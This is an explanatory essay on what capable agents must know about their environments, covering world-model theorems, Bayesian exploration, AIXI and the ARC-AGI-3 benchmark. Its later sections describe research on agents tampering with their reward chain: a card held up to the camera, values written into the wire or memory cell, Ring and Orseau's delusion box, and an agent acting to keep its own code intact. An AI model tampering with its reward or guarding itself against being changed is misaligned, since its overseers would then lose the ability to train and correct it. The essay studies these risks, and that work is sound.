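The agent has a maximum depth n and a failure rate δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, it must succeed at least 45% of the time at a goal that the best policy achieves 50% of the time.

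Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues prove that for n greater than 1, the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ of this probability, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

Some values of the bound show how it behaves:

| True probability P | Failure rate δ | Bound at n = 101 | Bound at n = 10,001 |
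| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.0075 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.022 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0047 | 0.00047 |

Depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on every goal up to depth 10,001 must still have learned this probability to within 0.022. The last row shows that an agent can be fairly capable and still know little about rare events. At n = 101, the permitted error is almost five times the probability, so if a lever delivers a pellet once in 1,000 presses, the bound doesn't require the agent to know that the lever ever delivers one.

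The proof extracts these probabilities by offering the agent either-or goals. Suppose an observer wants to know how often the can-collecting robot gets through a search on a low battery without running flat. The true probability is 0.6. The observer sets a goal that involves ten such searches and gives the robot two ways to achieve it. If the robot's very first action is A, it succeeds if the battery survives at most r of the ten searches. If its first action is B, it succeeds if the battery survives more than r. The robot has to choose before it starts searching, and its chances are as follows:

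| r | Chance of success after A (at most r) | Chance of success after B (more than r) | Best first action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.83 | B |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.63 | B |
| 6 | 0.62 | 0.38 | A |
| 7 | 0.83 | 0.17 | A |

An optimal robot switches from B to A when r goes from 5 to 6, which happens only if the true probability is between about 0.55 and 0.65. With 100 searches instead of ten, the observer could narrow the range to a width of about 0.01. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 could choose either action at r = 5 and r = 6, but it would still have to choose B at r = 4 and A at r = 7, so its choices would give a rougher estimate of the probability.

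The observer needs only the robot's first action in response to each goal. By repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state, the observer can recover the whole transition function without looking inside the robot's program.

This result depends on the depth of the agent's goals. Suppose the goal is for the battery to be high at the next step. The agent should recharge if recharging achieves this with probability 0.9 and searching with probability 0.1, but it should also recharge if the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must meet immediately after its first action, no procedure can use its policy to bound any individual transition probability. Such an agent might have a world model, but it doesn't need one to succeed. This is relevant to proposals for making agents safer by giving them short horizons.

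Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random actions of varying length. Agents trained on longer records could handle deeper goals, and the procedure extracted more accurate probabilities from them. The average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which the agent's average failure rate was at most 0.04. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them, but the procedure still worked.

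Even in this very small environment, testing 100 thresholds for each combination of state, action and next state would take 200,000 queries, and that number grows with the square of the number of states. The procedure in this form is infeasible for an agent that sees the world through a camera.

### Randomness, partial observation and memory

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

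The either-or goals are less informative when agents can choose at random. An agent that flipped a coin between A and B would succeed half the time whatever the probabilities were, so its choices would reveal nothing about them. Yet its failure rate on these goals would never exceed 0.5, because the best possible success rate is at most 1. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be below 0.5. The resulting bound is somewhat weaker. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, it is about 0.12 at depth 101 and 0.0093 at depth 10,001, compared with 0.075 and 0.0075 for agents that don't randomize.

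Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough to reveal the probabilities. The goals in the original proof combine a huge number of alternatives, because there are many orders in which a given number of searches can succeed. Goals with only two alternatives will do. Three such questions already narrow down the robot's probability P of surviving a search:

- Offered one survival or one failure, the robot chooses survival, so P is above 0.5.
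- Offered two survivals in a row or one failure, it chooses the failure, because 0.36 is less than 0.4. P is therefore below about 0.62.
- Offered three survivals in a row or two failures in a row, it chooses the survivals, because 0.216 is more than 0.16. P is therefore above about 0.57.

Cifuentes extends the result to partial observation, proving that it holds even if all states look identical to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true states, and that an agent with unlimited time can achieve them by choosing the right first action and then moving at random. To choose that first action well, it has to know the probabilities. It may complete the goal without ever finding out. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world. Cifuentes also notes that the result might fail if the agent had to reach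 its goals quickly.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) approaches partial observation differently, using bets to test what an agent must be able to predict about its future observations. The agent needs only a low average regret across these bets, so it can fail badly at some of them. This requirement fits real agents better, including those in the 2025 experiment.

Suppose an event has probability 0.5 + m or 0.5 − m, and the agent makes the wrong bet with probability w. Measured as a proportion of the best possible success rate, its regret is

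regret = w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

If the event has probability 0.8, then m = 0.3 and the regret is 0.75w. An agent with a regret of 0.03 makes the wrong choice only 4% of the time. If the event has probability 0.51, an agent with the same regret makes the wrong choice about three quarters of the time. A competent agent must therefore get the clear cases right, but we can infer little from its competence about how well it judges the close ones.

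The same reasoning shows when an agent needs memory. In the key-to-door task, suppose the agent can't see at the door whether it has the key. The door opens with probability 0.9 if the agent picked up the key earlier and 0.1 if it didn't. An agent that remembers nothing about the pickup must bet the same way in both cases. However it bets, its average regret over the two cases is about 0.44, so any agent that does better must remember something that depends on whether it picked up the key.

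An agent should make the same even-odds bet whether an event's probability is 0.6 or 0.9, so the bet doesn't reveal how likely the event is. Nayebi therefore lets the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. The chance at which the agent switches to the lottery is its estimate of the event's probability. With ten different lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, the typical error is at most 0.15.

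Nayebi proves that the interventional probabilities, P(next state | state, do(action)), do not in general determine what would have happened in the same trial after a different action. In the earlier lever example, an agent can choose perfectly without knowing whether the lever is disconnected or reverses each outcome.

### Agents with a single reward

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has one reward function rather than thousands of different goals. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) work out how much such an agent's policy reveals about its environment.

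They consider an environment with n states and m actions, and a reward that depends only on the state and isn't the same everywhere. The agent acts optimally, without randomness or memory, so its policy is a list of one action for each state. There are mⁿ such lists. At first, an observer considers every possible set of transition probabilities equally likely. Harwood and colleagues prove that learning which policy is optimal then gives the observer exactly

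n log₂ m bits

of information about the environment.

The proof relies on symmetry. If one policy is best in an environment, we can make any other policy best by swapping the effects of the two policies' actions wherever they differ. Each policy is therefore best in an equal share of the possible environments, so learning which one is best rules out all but 1/mⁿ of those environments. The result holds for every non-constant reward function, whether the agent maximizes its average reward or its discounted total.

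The 2025 experiment used an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where the policy provides about 46 bits of information. But describing that environment takes 1,900 separate probabilities, so a policy that perfectly maximizes one reward can leave most of them almost entirely undetermined. This fits He and colleagues' finding that MuZero's model predicted rewards well for the agent's usual behavior and poorly for other behavior.

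The formula usually applies even if the agent cares about only one step. This is consistent with the result that agents with immediate goals need no world model, because the formula measures how much information an observer gains, while that result concerns whether the information limits the individual probabilities. Learning that recharging is more likely than searching to produce a high battery rules out half the possibilities, which is one bit. But it puts no limit on either probability, since they could be 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1.

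Harwood and colleagues leave nearly optimal agents to future work. They also assume that the observer starts with no reason to think one action more effective than another. An observer who already knew a lot about the environment could learn less from the policy.

### What "contains" means

In all these theorems, an agent "contains" a world model in the sense that someone could work out the model from its behavior. Richens and colleagues caution that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, and Levine notes that the 2024 theorem leaves open how, or even whether, the agent represents the model internally. An agent that looked up every first action in a table would satisfy the 2025 theorem as well as one that simulated the future. The table would be impractically large, because the number of possible goals grows extremely fast with depth. A real agent with such broad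 abilities would therefore probably compute its answers from something more compact, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

The theorems establish more than the older idea that a consistent agent acts *as if* it had beliefs. Richens and colleagues point out that one can assign beliefs and preferences even to an agent that acts entirely at random. They can recover the true transition probabilities because they assume that the agent succeeds in the real world. If they instead assumed that the agent chooses well according to its own world model, the same queries would recover that model, including its mistakes.

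To extract a model from an agent's behavior, an observer must also know the agent's goal. As Levine explains, the same behavior can fit many combinations of a goal and a model. A robot that keeps returning to its charger may have the goal of collecting cans and a model that predicts a full battery will help, or its goal may simply be a full battery.

The 2025 theorem has no reward function, so it covers reward only if the source of the reward is part of the state. Suppose the can-collecting robot's reward comes from a counter on its body. If the state includes the counter's reading, an observer can set goals such as "search, and have the counter go up". A robot that could handle long chains of these goals must have learned how likely a search is to raise the counter, and that knowledge is a reward model. If the state includes only the cans and the battery, the theorem implies nothing about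 whether the robot can predict its reward.

Even if the state includes the counter, the robot need not know what makes the counter go up. Richens and colleagues show that when two parts of the state change in the same step, the transition function generally doesn't determine whether one causes the other. The robot could know that a can and a higher reading usually arrive together without knowing whether the can raises the reading. It would need to know this if someone might hold the counter still or turn it by hand. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to cope with changes to its environment than to pursue new goals in the same environment. Nayebi similarly points out that no such theorem can show that an agent must draw distinctions its tasks never test.

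### Looking inside model-free networks

Researchers can also look for a world model inside a trained network. They often train a small program, called a probe, to read some feature of the world from the network's internal activity. They then change that activity and check whether the network behaves as though the feature had changed.

Richens and Everitt describe a 2022 example in which Li and others trained a language-model architecture to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to match the new position, even when that position was unlike any in the training data.

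Richens and colleagues do not count a representation of the present board as a world model, which in their sense must predict what follows from each action. They also argue that tests of this kind risk circular reasoning, because expecting a network to respond sensibly to such changes assumes that it has a causal model. This objection is fair against studies that take sensible responses for granted, but it is weaker against the Othello experiment, where the network could have failed the test.

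Richens and colleagues cite work by Bush and others (2025) as a sign that model-free agents may learn to plan without a built-in model or search procedure. Bush and others studied Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a careless push can leave a box permanently stuck. An agent might solve such puzzles using a large stock of learned reactions, so success alone does not demonstrate planning. To demonstrate it convincingly, researchers would have to identify a representation of moves the agent has not yet made and show that changing this representation changes what the agent then does.

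## Holding several hypotheses about reward and testing them

The can-collecting robot stops searching on a low battery after it has to be rescued once. Its world model stores a single estimate of the reward for such a search, −3, and doesn't record that the estimate comes from one try. An agent that keeps several hypotheses about what earns reward, with a probability for each, can work out whether another try is worth the risk.

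Suppose an agent faces a lever and a light, and considers three explanations of its rewards:

- A: a press brings a reward with probability 0.8.
- B: a press brings a reward with probability 0.8 when the light is on and 0.1 when it is off.
- C: a reward comes with probability 0.3 at every step, whatever the agent does.

After each step, the agent updates the probability of each hypothesis h by Bayes' rule, as the robot with the unreliable gauge did for its battery level:

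new b(h) ∝ b(h) × P(r, s′ | s, a, h)

Here b is the agent's belief, which now covers hypotheses instead of battery levels. The agent starts by giving each of the three hypotheses a probability of one third. It presses with the light on and gets a reward, then presses with the light off and gets nothing.

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After a reward with the light on | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
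| After no reward with the light off | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.19 |

The first press leaves A and B equally probable because they predicted the reward equally well, and no number of presses with the light on would make one more probable than the other. The agent predicts the next reward using a Bayesian mixture, which is the average of the hypotheses' predictions weighted by their probabilities. The mixture now gives a press with the light off a 0.24 chance of a reward.

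If the agent treated that 0.24 as a fixed fact about the lever, it would have no reason to run a test. It also has to consider that the next outcome will change its belief, and that a better belief will improve its later choices. The Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process achieves this by making the belief part of the state:

V(s, b) = maxₐ Σ P(r, s′ | s, b, a) × [r + γV(s′, b′)]

The sum runs over possible rewards and next states, and b′ is the belief the agent would hold after seeing them. The version in *Reinforcement Learning* assumes the agent knows the reward function and is unsure only about transitions. Also summing over rewards extends the equation to an agent that doesn't know what earns reward.

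An agent that solved this equation would need no separate bonus for curiosity. As *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) explains, it explores only when exploring raises its expected return over the time it has. But the equation is intractable in general. With two actions and two possible outcomes at each step, there are about 268 million (4¹⁴) possible histories of 14 steps.

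### When a test is worth its cost

Some cases are small enough to solve by hand. Suppose one lever pays 0.6 at every press, and the agent knows this. It has never pressed the other lever. It gives a probability of 0.1 to the hypothesis that this lever always pays 1, and 0.9 to the hypothesis that it always pays 0. (If the agent instead knew that the lever paid out at random on one press in ten, it would have nothing to learn and should never press it.)

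With n presses left, the known lever brings 0.6n. If the agent tries the other lever first, then with probability 0.1 it gets 1 now and at every later press. With probability 0.9 it gets nothing now and goes back to the known lever. The expected total is

0.1n + 0.9 × 0.6(n − 1) = 0.64n − 0.54.

This exceeds 0.6n when n is above 13.5. With 13 presses left, testing brings 7.78 and the known lever brings 7.80, so the agent should stay with the known lever. With 14 left, testing brings 8.42 and the known lever brings 8.40, so the agent should test.

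The value of information gives the same answer and applies more widely. It is the expected return of an agent that gets an answer before it chooses, minus the expected return of one that must choose without it:

value of information = E[maxₐ E(return | a, answer)] − maxₐ E(return | a)

For a single press, this is (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6) − 0.6 = 0.04. It can't be negative, since the agent can ignore the result, and it is zero if no result would change the agent's choice. The test lowers expected reward by 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 on the first press and raises it by 0.04 on each of the n − 1 later presses. So the agent should test when 0.04(n − 1) > 0.5, which again means 14 or more presses.

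The less likely a hypothesis is, the more presses the agent needs for a test to be worthwhile. If it gave a probability of 0.01 to the hypothesis that the lever always gives a reward of 1, it would need 149 presses. The gain from testing also shrinks with each press the agent delays, so if the test is worthwhile here, the agent should do it immediately.

*Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013) traces the value of information to work by Howard in 1966. Calculating it for one test at a time takes much less computation than planning over all future beliefs, but can lead to very poor choices. Suppose the second lever gives a reward of 1 either 90% of the time or 30% of the time, and the agent gives the better case a probability of 0.2. One success raises the lever's expected reward only to 0.56, still below the first lever's 0.6. A single press can't change the agent's choice, so it has no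 value as information. Two successes in a row would raise the expected reward to 0.72, but an agent that values one press at a time never tries the second lever.

The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a 1999 proposal by Dearden and others to calculate how much an agent would gain if trying an action once revealed its true value. This gain is an upper bound on what one try can yield, and it is positive in this example. But the survey warns that looking one step ahead can miss much of what an action might reveal.

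### Thompson sampling

Thompson proposed the rule now called Thompson sampling in the 1933 paper that posed the problem of two untested treatments. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts as though that hypothesis were true, updates the probabilities on the result, and draws again. With the two levers, the agent draws "always pays 1" a tenth of the time, so it presses the untested lever with probability 0.1 at each step until it has tried that lever once. The table gives the expected totals.

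| Presses left | Never test | Test at once | Thompson sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 3.00 | 2.66 | 2.83 |
| 14 | 8.40 | 8.42 | 8.27 |
| 100 | 60.00 | 63.46 | 63.10 |
| 1,000 | 600.00 | 639.46 | 639.10 |

Thompson sampling ignores the time left. With five presses left, it may use one on a test that loses more reward than the remaining presses can recover. With 1,000 left, it should test on the first press but on average doesn't do so until the tenth. However long the agent runs, though, this delay reduces the total reward by only about 0.36, which is a small loss for avoiding the planning problem.

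A more serious weakness of Thompson sampling is that it never takes an action only to gain information. Suppose one of ten levers gives a reward of 1, and a sign behind a door shows which, but opening the door uses up a step. Under each hypothesis, the best action is to press the rewarding lever immediately, so a Thompson-sampling agent never opens the door. It needs 5.5 presses on average to find the lever. With ten steps left, a Bayes-adaptive agent would open the door and press the right lever on its second step. Inspecting a reward mechanism without collecting any reward is, like opening the door, an action that yields only information.

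### AIXI: every computable hypothesis at once

So far, somebody has supplied the agent with a short list of hypotheses. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter worked out what happens if the list includes every environment that a computer program could simulate. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, defines the resulting agent, AIXI, in a single line:

aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

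The last sum runs over every program q that, given the agent's actions, would output exactly the past and imagined observations and rewards. ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight. With the alternating maximums and sums, AIXI plans ahead to the end of its life at step m, taking the best action at each of its turns and averaging over what might follow. It learns by dropping a program from the sum once the program's output disagrees with what has happened.

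Each program AIXI considers generates rewards as well as observations. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that AIXI is therefore uncertain about the reward function, just as it is about everything else. AIXI also explores without being specifically instructed to, and stops exploring once it is certain enough.

No computer can run AIXI. To weigh a program, AIXI must know what it would output, but some programs run forever without producing their next output, and no general method can identify all of them. A weaker requirement is that AIXI be computable in the limit, meaning that a procedure keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on the right one, even if nobody can tell when it has. Hutter described AIXI with a fixed lifetime as computable in the limit. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that AIXI with an infinite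 future, as usually defined, is not. One obstacle is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and detecting a tie is harder than choosing between them. An agent that accepts an action whose value is within some small ε of the best avoids this obstacle, and with a changed definition of value it is computable in the limit.

Practical approximations use fewer hypotheses. MC-AIXI-CTW, the best-known one in Hutter's 2012 account, considers only models that predict from a limited stretch of recent history. It learned tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man without being given the rules.

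Even with unlimited computing power, AIXI would depend on its prior, the weights it initially gives its hypotheses. Favoring shorter programs doesn't make the prior neutral, because a program's length depends on the programming language. *AIXIjs* (2017) gives a theorem that for any computable policy, some prior of this general kind makes each of that policy's actions the only optimal one, as long as the policy's expected reward stays above a chosen minimum. In the lever example, suppose the prior gives a probability of 0.9 to the hypothesis that pressing the second lever permanently stops both levers from giving reward, and 0.1 to the hypothesis that the second lever always gives a reward of 1. With n steps left, the expected reward is 0.1n for testing the second lever and 0.6n for staying with the first. The agent therefore never tests the second lever, however much time remains, and never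 collects the evidence that would correct its belief.

With a bad enough prior, AIXI may never learn to act optimally. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding Thompson sampling can alleviate this, since the agent then occasionally acts on hypotheses it considers unlikely. The drawback is that the agent will eventually press the second lever, even if doing so really does stop all payment.

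### Learning to explore by training on many tasks

Genewein and colleagues describe a more practical way to approach the same ideal. A large network that learns to predict well across a wide range of tasks can approximate a Bayesian mixture without storing a list of hypotheses. Meta-reinforcement learning applies this idea to agents that act. Designers train a network with memory on thousands of tasks and reward it for its total return over each episode, including the part it spends identifying the task.

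Suppose each training episode gives the network 100 presses on a new machine with two levers. The first lever always gives a reward of 0.6. The second always gives 1 on one machine in ten and nothing on the others. The network gets the most reward on average by pressing the second lever once, then staying with it if it gives 1 and switching to the first if it gives nothing. After training, the weights no longer change, and they have in effect absorbed the prior that one machine in ten has a rewarding second lever. Whatever the network learns about a new machine goes into its memory, which holds its belief about that machine's second lever.

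The example also shows how such training can fail. If episodes lasted ten presses, the same training would teach the network never to test, because a test needs at least 14 presses to make up for the reward it gives up. If the second lever never gave a reward during training, nothing in that training would lead the network to try it later.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes the best-known experiment of this type. DeepMind trained its adaptive agent, AdA, on a vast range of tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, with an automatic curriculum that chose which tasks to practice. AdA is a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. In many of the tasks, hidden rules determined what happened when objects touched. On new tasks, AdA tried out combinations of objects and exploited the ones that worked, and it improved over repeated attempts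 about as quickly as people did. But AdA was given a description of the goal, so the experiments tested whether it could discover the rules, not whether it could discover what counted as success.

### Games that don't state the goal

Since March 2026, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation has tested both. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of 135 puzzle games on a grid of 64 × 64 colored cells. The player has up to five keys and an undo key, and can click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the objective. The prompt for a language model reads "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win," followed by instructions on how to reply. Each game has several levels, the first of which is easy. The player wins a level by meeting a condition that they have to discover, so a hypothesis about that condition is a hypothesis about reward.

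The scoring penalizes actions used for tests. For each level, it divides the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the system took and squares the result, so a system that takes 100 actions where the baseline takes 10 scores 1%. The designers kept a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level. They also required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries.

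When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning setting, and 98.6% at the same setting with different supporting software. Its best score, at a lower reasoning setting, was 99.9%. In the 98.6% run, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

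The main difference between the two sets of software is that the first keeps only the notes the model chooses to write from one move to the next, while the second also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of the same two features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In Bayes-adaptive planning, the belief is part of the state, so it isn't surprising that a model does worse if it has to rebuild its belief from notes at every move. We can't tell from the scores alone how much of the gap comes from this.

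In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) examined whether players hold and test hypotheses. They recorded people thinking aloud as they played and compared these recordings with published records of language-model agents. The human data cover 144 successful attempts by 64 people. Most comparisons use 119 successful attempts by agents with specialized supporting software.

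The researchers found 83 occasions on which an agent didn't know the goal of a level. The agent had at least one possible goal in mind on 79 of them, while people had one on 36 of 57 such occasions. In one game, an agent built on Claude noted that it didn't know the goal, considered whether it had to align a shape with a target or fit the shape into a template, and used what happened next to identify the winning condition.

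For both people and agents, about 49% of the actions meant to gather information tested a specific hypothesis. People more often explored with no hypothesis (41% against 11%), while agents more often combined several purposes. Some of this difference may arise because agents write out guesses in their reasoning that people may not say aloud. GPT-5.6 Sol also did most of the labeling, although the researchers checked samples by hand and found few errors. The records include only successes on the public games, which are easier than the private ones, so they can't be used to measure how often agents get stuck on a wrong idea.

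Reward corrects a hypothesis only if the hypothesis leads to actions that fail, so an agent can succeed while holding a false one. The agents accepted 593 false conclusions about how the games worked, and the researchers saw them correct 451. They apparently kept the other 142 in attempts that they still won. *Tycho* (2026), which presents an agent that can write its world model as a program, cites an analysis of similar failures, in which a model may identify an action's immediate effect correctly but draw the wrong general rule from it, or finish a level without learning anything it can use in the next.

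ARC Prize cautions that the games are deterministic and have closed-ended goals. The program that runs each game also decides when a level is complete, and nothing the player presses or clicks is meant to affect how it decides. An agent would therefore act the same way whether it believed that it wins by solving the puzzle or by doing whatever makes the program register a win, so it would gain nothing by testing which is true. A high score is evidence that a model can discover a game's winning condition, but not that it would investigate how the win gets recorded. In a separate setup, Astra could run its own code, and ARC Prize saw no sign that it tried to break out of the sandbox, the isolated system in which it ran.

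AIXI stands outside its environment in a similar way. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to someone playing a video game, who affects the game only through the controller and sees it only on the screen. AIXI's hypotheses can include every computable account of where rewards come from, but not the fact that its own machinery is part of the world it acts on.

A physical agent has no such separation. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen imagines a box that displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera that sends the number to an agent as its reward. The agent could have a distal model, in which reward depends on what the box displays, or a proximal model, in which it depends on what the camera sends. If the agent can reach the camera, the two models can lead to different actions, so it is useful for the agent to learn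 which is right.

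## Why past rewards cannot show what reward depends on

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an agent can't learn from its past rewards what those rewards depend on, and that a sufficiently capable agent would run an experiment to find out. In the paper's example, a box displays a number from 0 to 1 that rates how good the world is, and the rating is assumed to be always right. A camera films the box, and a program reads the digits in the image and passes the number to the agent as its reward.

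With the infallible box, an agent's misbehavior can't be blamed on somebody rewarding the wrong thing, as it often is. That was the problem in a well-known racing game, where an agent steered its boat around picking up bonus items instead of racing. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen says he dislikes the term "specification gaming" for such cases because it implies that a careful enough designer could have specified the reward correctly. No measure could be better than the box, and he argues that the agent goes wrong anyway.

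Cohen says that an agent's program picks actions based on its observations, and that he has seen no convincing way to turn an instruction like "make the world better" into a program that does what the instruction means, though he doesn't think it's impossible. Today's language models follow written instructions, but developers train them to do so partly with ratings and scores, which also reach the training program through a chain of physical steps.

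### Four hypotheses that fit every reward

Suppose nothing has ever interfered with this chain. Then each of the following fits every reward the agent has received:

- Reward equals the number on the box.
- Reward equals the number the camera sees.
- Reward equals the number on the wire that runs from the digit-reading program to the agent.
- Reward equals the number in the memory cell where the agent's program looks it up.

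The box hypothesis is called the distal model and the camera hypothesis is called the proximal model, because the box is farther than the camera from the agent's own computation. The wire and the memory cell are even closer than the camera.

More data of the same kind can't help the agent choose. Both models predict it equally well, so if the agent starts with a probability of 0.1 for the proximal model and 0.9 for the distal one, it will still have those probabilities after a million undisturbed steps. To learn more, it needs a case in which the numbers differ. It could hold a card with another number on it between the box and the camera, or interfere further along the chain:

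| What the agent does | Box | Camera | Wire | Memory cell | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Holds up a card showing 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Puts 0.9 on the wire | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Writes 1 in the memory cell | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

The card test refutes the distal model, but it can't show whether reward depends on the camera, the wire or the memory cell. Even if the distal model included a 1% chance that some fault would produce a reward of 0.2 at that moment, a single trial would raise the probability of the proximal model from 0.1 to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 0.92.

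No experiment could favor the box in the same way. The agent learns about its reward only from numbers that have already come down the chain, so the hypothesis that reward is whatever number arrives will fit every reward it gets. Cohen and colleagues describe this as a failure to separate a message from its referent, the thing the message is about. People may send a large reward to tell the agent that they like something about the world. The agent may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward, and "no observation can refute that." In the abstract of the journal version, Cohen and colleagues call the ambiguity "fundamental" and make their conclusion depend on "a few assumptions".

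The words "proximal" and "distal" come from the problem of distal content in the philosophy of mind. Some philosophers hold that a mental state is about whatever reliably causes it. When a frog sees a fly, the fly changes the light reaching the frog's eye, the light changes the activity of its nerves, and that activity produces a brain state that makes the frog snap. Since the fly, the light and the nerve activity normally occur together, these philosophers have to explain why the brain state is about the fly and not about the light.

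If the frog snaps at a pellet, a philosopher can say it mistook the pellet for a fly. Likewise, the designers of the box could say the reward from the card was a false report. But an agent built to maximize the number it receives has no reason to value a false report less than a true one.

### The delusion box

Others had already predicted that an agent would take control of its own reward signal. The entry *Delusion Box* notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued this about AIXI, the idealized agent that considers every computable environment. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, then gave the idea a formal setting. They place a programmable device, the delusion box, between the world and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program d for the device. If the world sends the observation oᵉ, the agent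 receives

o = d(oᵉ).

At first, the device passes everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau ask what four kinds of agent, all modeled on AIXI, would do with it.

| Agent | What it tries to maximize | What it does with the delusion box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement-learning | Total reward | Sets its reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | The chance of soon seeing observations that count as reaching a goal | Generates those observations |
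| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Generates a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | How many possible environments its observations rule out | Doesn't use it consistently, because its own output tells it little about the world |

For the reinforcement-learning agent, they also work out how sure it must be that the device exists. Let P be that probability and r̄ the average reward the agent can earn without the device. Using the device brings an expected reward of at least P per step. Leaving it alone brings at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, on the generous assumption that a world without the device pays the full reward. The agent therefore uses the device once

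P > 1/(2 − r̄).

With r̄ = 0.6, the threshold is 0.71. It is so high because the calculation compares relying on the device with never touching it. An agent that can try the device once and then go back to work needs much less confidence.

Ring and Orseau present these results as statements with supporting arguments, not as theorems. They also assume the agent has already explored enough to be sure enough of the device for their arguments to hold. Cohen and colleagues try to explain why an agent would explore that much.

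In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) compares the reinforcement-learning agent to rats that pressed a bar to send current into their brains' reward center in a 1954 experiment by Olds and Milner. He considers the analogy exact for agents with a reward signal, but not for other kinds. Ring and Orseau point out that, unlike a human drug user, their reinforcement-learning agent can still reason and receive accurate information about everything except its reward, because it alters nothing else. Their goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they stop receiving accurate information about the world.

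Ring and Orseau consider an agent that uses the delusion box to keep its reward at 1, in an environment that can also replace the agent's program with a simple one that always sets the reward to 0. The agent can then lose reward only by losing its program. They argue that the best reinforcement-learning agent in this case behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its own code intact.

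### Four assumptions that lead to a test

Cohen and colleagues make six assumptions. Four of them lead to the experiment with the card.

The first is that a sufficiently advanced agent will form hypotheses about how an unfamiliar environment works, and do so at least as well as people. *Advanced Artificial Agents* gives the example of an agent that talks with a depressed patient. The agent could hardly do better than a human therapist unless it was at least as good at forming hypotheses about what causes the depression and what might relieve it. In the interview, Cohen gives the example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use its early attempts to find out what earns reward in each game.

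Cohen, quoted in the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, explains why an agent would consider the camera. If people can think of several ways an agent's actions might affect its rewards, a very advanced agent can be expected to think of them too.

Liu and colleagues' study of puzzle games gives this assumption some support, since the language-model agents nearly always had a hypothesis about the goal when they didn't know the real one. But those hypotheses were about the rules of a game, and the study doesn't show that an agent would also form hypotheses about how the game's result reaches it. Cohen also accepts that an agent with a narrow task could do very well without such reasoning. The next section covers a different objection, that a trained agent may form these hypotheses and still not aim at reward.

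The second assumption is that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. Cohen doesn't think this has to be true, and has designed an agent that doesn't satisfy it. But he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that do.

The assumption may also be stronger than necessary. An agent that uses Thompson sampling gives no weight to the value of information, but if it assigns the proximal model a probability of 0.1, it will act on that model about one time in ten. It will then try to control what the camera sees, and learn the same thing as an agent that deliberately ran a test.

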